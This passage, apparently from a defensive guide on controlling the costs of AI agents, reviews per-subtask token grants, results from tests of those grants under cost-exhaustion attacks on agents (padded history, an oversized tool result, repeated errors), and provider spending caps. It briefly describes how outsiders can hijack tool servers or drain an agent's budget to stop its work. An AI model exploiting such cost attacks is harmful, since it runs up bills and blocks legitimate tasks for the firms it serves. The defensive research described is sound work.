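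Few tool servers have such safeguards. Zhang and colleagues read all the code of 95 randomly chosen public projects for MCP servers and connections. Seventeen had at least one of the four kinds of limit, and only one project limited cost. The maintainers of MCP's Python library replied that the host application is responsible for controlling what returns to the model. That seems right, because a hijacked server would not enforce its own limits, so the firm should put the gates in its own harness or gateway.

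### Grants that a restart cannot renew

A per-agent budget offers little protection if a failed agent receives a new budget. Chen and colleagues therefore attach each grant to a subtask. Before work begins, a program outside the agents divides the task into a fixed set of subtasks. Each subtask receives at most one ordinary grant, even if its agent is restarted, renamed or given a different plan. Creating extra identities within a task therefore gives no advantage either.

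The program releases the next subtask's grant only after checking the business records, for example to confirm that an order exists. An agent's report that it has finished is not enough.

To choose the size of a grant, Chen and colleagues measured how much successful ordinary runs needed. Because of the reservations, this is more than the tokens that a run finally uses. If *c* is the use of a call and *q* is its reservation, the need is

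Y = the largest value of (c₁ + … + cⱼ₋₁ + qⱼ) over all calls j

Suppose an agent makes three calls for a subtask, reserving 7,000, 8,000 and 9,000 tokens but using only 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000. Before the third call, it has used 7,000 tokens and must reserve another 9,000, so it needs a grant of 16,000 even though it will use only 12,000 in total. Chen and colleagues take the 95th percentile of the grants needed across training tasks, adjust it for the tasks where the estimate would have been too low, and add 2%.

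If a subtask runs out of budget, the agent can try again using a recovery pool of 10% of the task's total cap. All subtasks share this pool, which is never refilled, and a maximum of three attempts.

Chen and colleagues tested the system on 127 tasks, most of them in customer service for airlines, shops, phone companies and banks. They compared it with an agent that followed the same set of subtasks without budgets. When nobody interfered, the budgets did not reduce task completion and barely changed token use. With Qwen3.8-Flash, both versions completed 76% of the tasks, and the budgets added 0.2% to token use. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the version with budgets completed 86% of the tasks, against 83% without them, and used 1.4% fewer tokens.

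The next table shows the Qwen results at the highest level of each kind of attack.

| Cost exploited | Average tokens without budgets | With budgets | Tasks completed without budgets | With budgets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unneeded text that stays in the history | 274,700 | 212,800 | 57% | 43% |
| One oversized tool result | 912,800 | About 211,000 | – | 3 points lower |
| Repeated errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 43% | 48% |

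Budgets made the largest difference when a single tool result was huge. They saved only 5% when errors repeated. When the history contained unneeded text, they saved 22.5% but reduced task success by 14 percentage points.

Across all attack levels, agents completed 55 to 64% of tasks with the recovery pool and 21 to 31% without it. So although a budget stops an outsider from running up the bill, the outsider may still be able to stop the work by using up the budget. If the payer's payroll task has its own grant and reads nothing from outside, an oversized email to the reader cannot use up that task's tokens.

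The design suits routine work best, because someone has to define the subtasks in advance and the program needs records that show whether each one is complete. An open-ended research task may lack both the predefined subtasks and the records. The attacks in the test followed a fixed script, so the results do not show what an outsider who knew the size of the grants could achieve.

### Provider caps and billing alerts

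Providers also enforce spending limits that agents cannot bypass, although some controls with similar names only send a warning. OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes alerts, which let requests continue, from hard limits, which make the service refuse them. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes caps that block a service until the next month, unless an administrator lifts them sooner. In March 2026, Google also added monthly caps for individual Gemini API projects (Stephen and Babar, 2026, *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*).

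| Control | What happens at the limit | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI spend alert | OpenAI sends a message and requests continue | Never stops use |
| OpenAI hard limit, for an organisation or project | OpenAI refuses further requests | Not immediate, so spending can slightly exceed the limit |
| Gemini API project cap | Google blocks further use | About ten minutes |
| Google Cloud spend cap, for one service in one project | Google pauses the service | Minutes for AI services |

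PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* gives the ten-minute figure, and IT Brief UK reports Google Cloud's target of minutes. Google Cloud also warns administrators when spending reaches 50%, 80% and 100% of the cap. Khan lists two more controls that stop use: Anthropic's spending limits for individual workspaces, and AWS budget actions, which withdraw access to a service at a set threshold.

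Customers generally pay for what they use during the delay, which can add up to

extra spending = spending per minute × delay in minutes

PPC Land mentions a developer whose charges grew by $200 in 20 minutes. At that speed, a ten-minute delay would add $100. The firm's account allows 100 requests a minute, so if each costs 3 cents, the same delay would add at most €30. A rate limit therefore also limits how far spending can exceed a cap. Google Cloud advises customers to set the cap slightly below the most they are willing to pay.

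What a setting does can also change. In May 2024, Willison (2024) welcomed a monthly cap on OpenAI projects that was supposed to reject requests above the limit. A later thread on OpenAI's forum, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, quotes a notice that requests would continue and that the budget only triggered alerts. OpenAI now offers both caps that block requests and budgets that only trigger alerts. Before relying on a cap, the firm could set it to a few euros on a test project and check that requests stop.

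Provider caps usually cover a whole project for a month, so they cannot protect one task or one agent within it. If the firm's three agents share a project, a runaway reader could reach the cap on the 20th and leave the payer without a model on payroll day. The firm could give each agent its own project, but OpenAI applies the organisation's limit as well as each project's, according to its *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits*.

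The conservation rule applies here too. Suppose the organisation's limit is €500 a month and the firm caps the reader's project at €300, the planner's at €100 and the payer's at €200. The reader and planner can spend €400 between them, which leaves the payer only €100 of its €200. If the caps are instead €250, €75 and €150, they add up to €475, so the payer can always spend its full €150. The remaining €25 covers charges that arrive after a cap takes effect.
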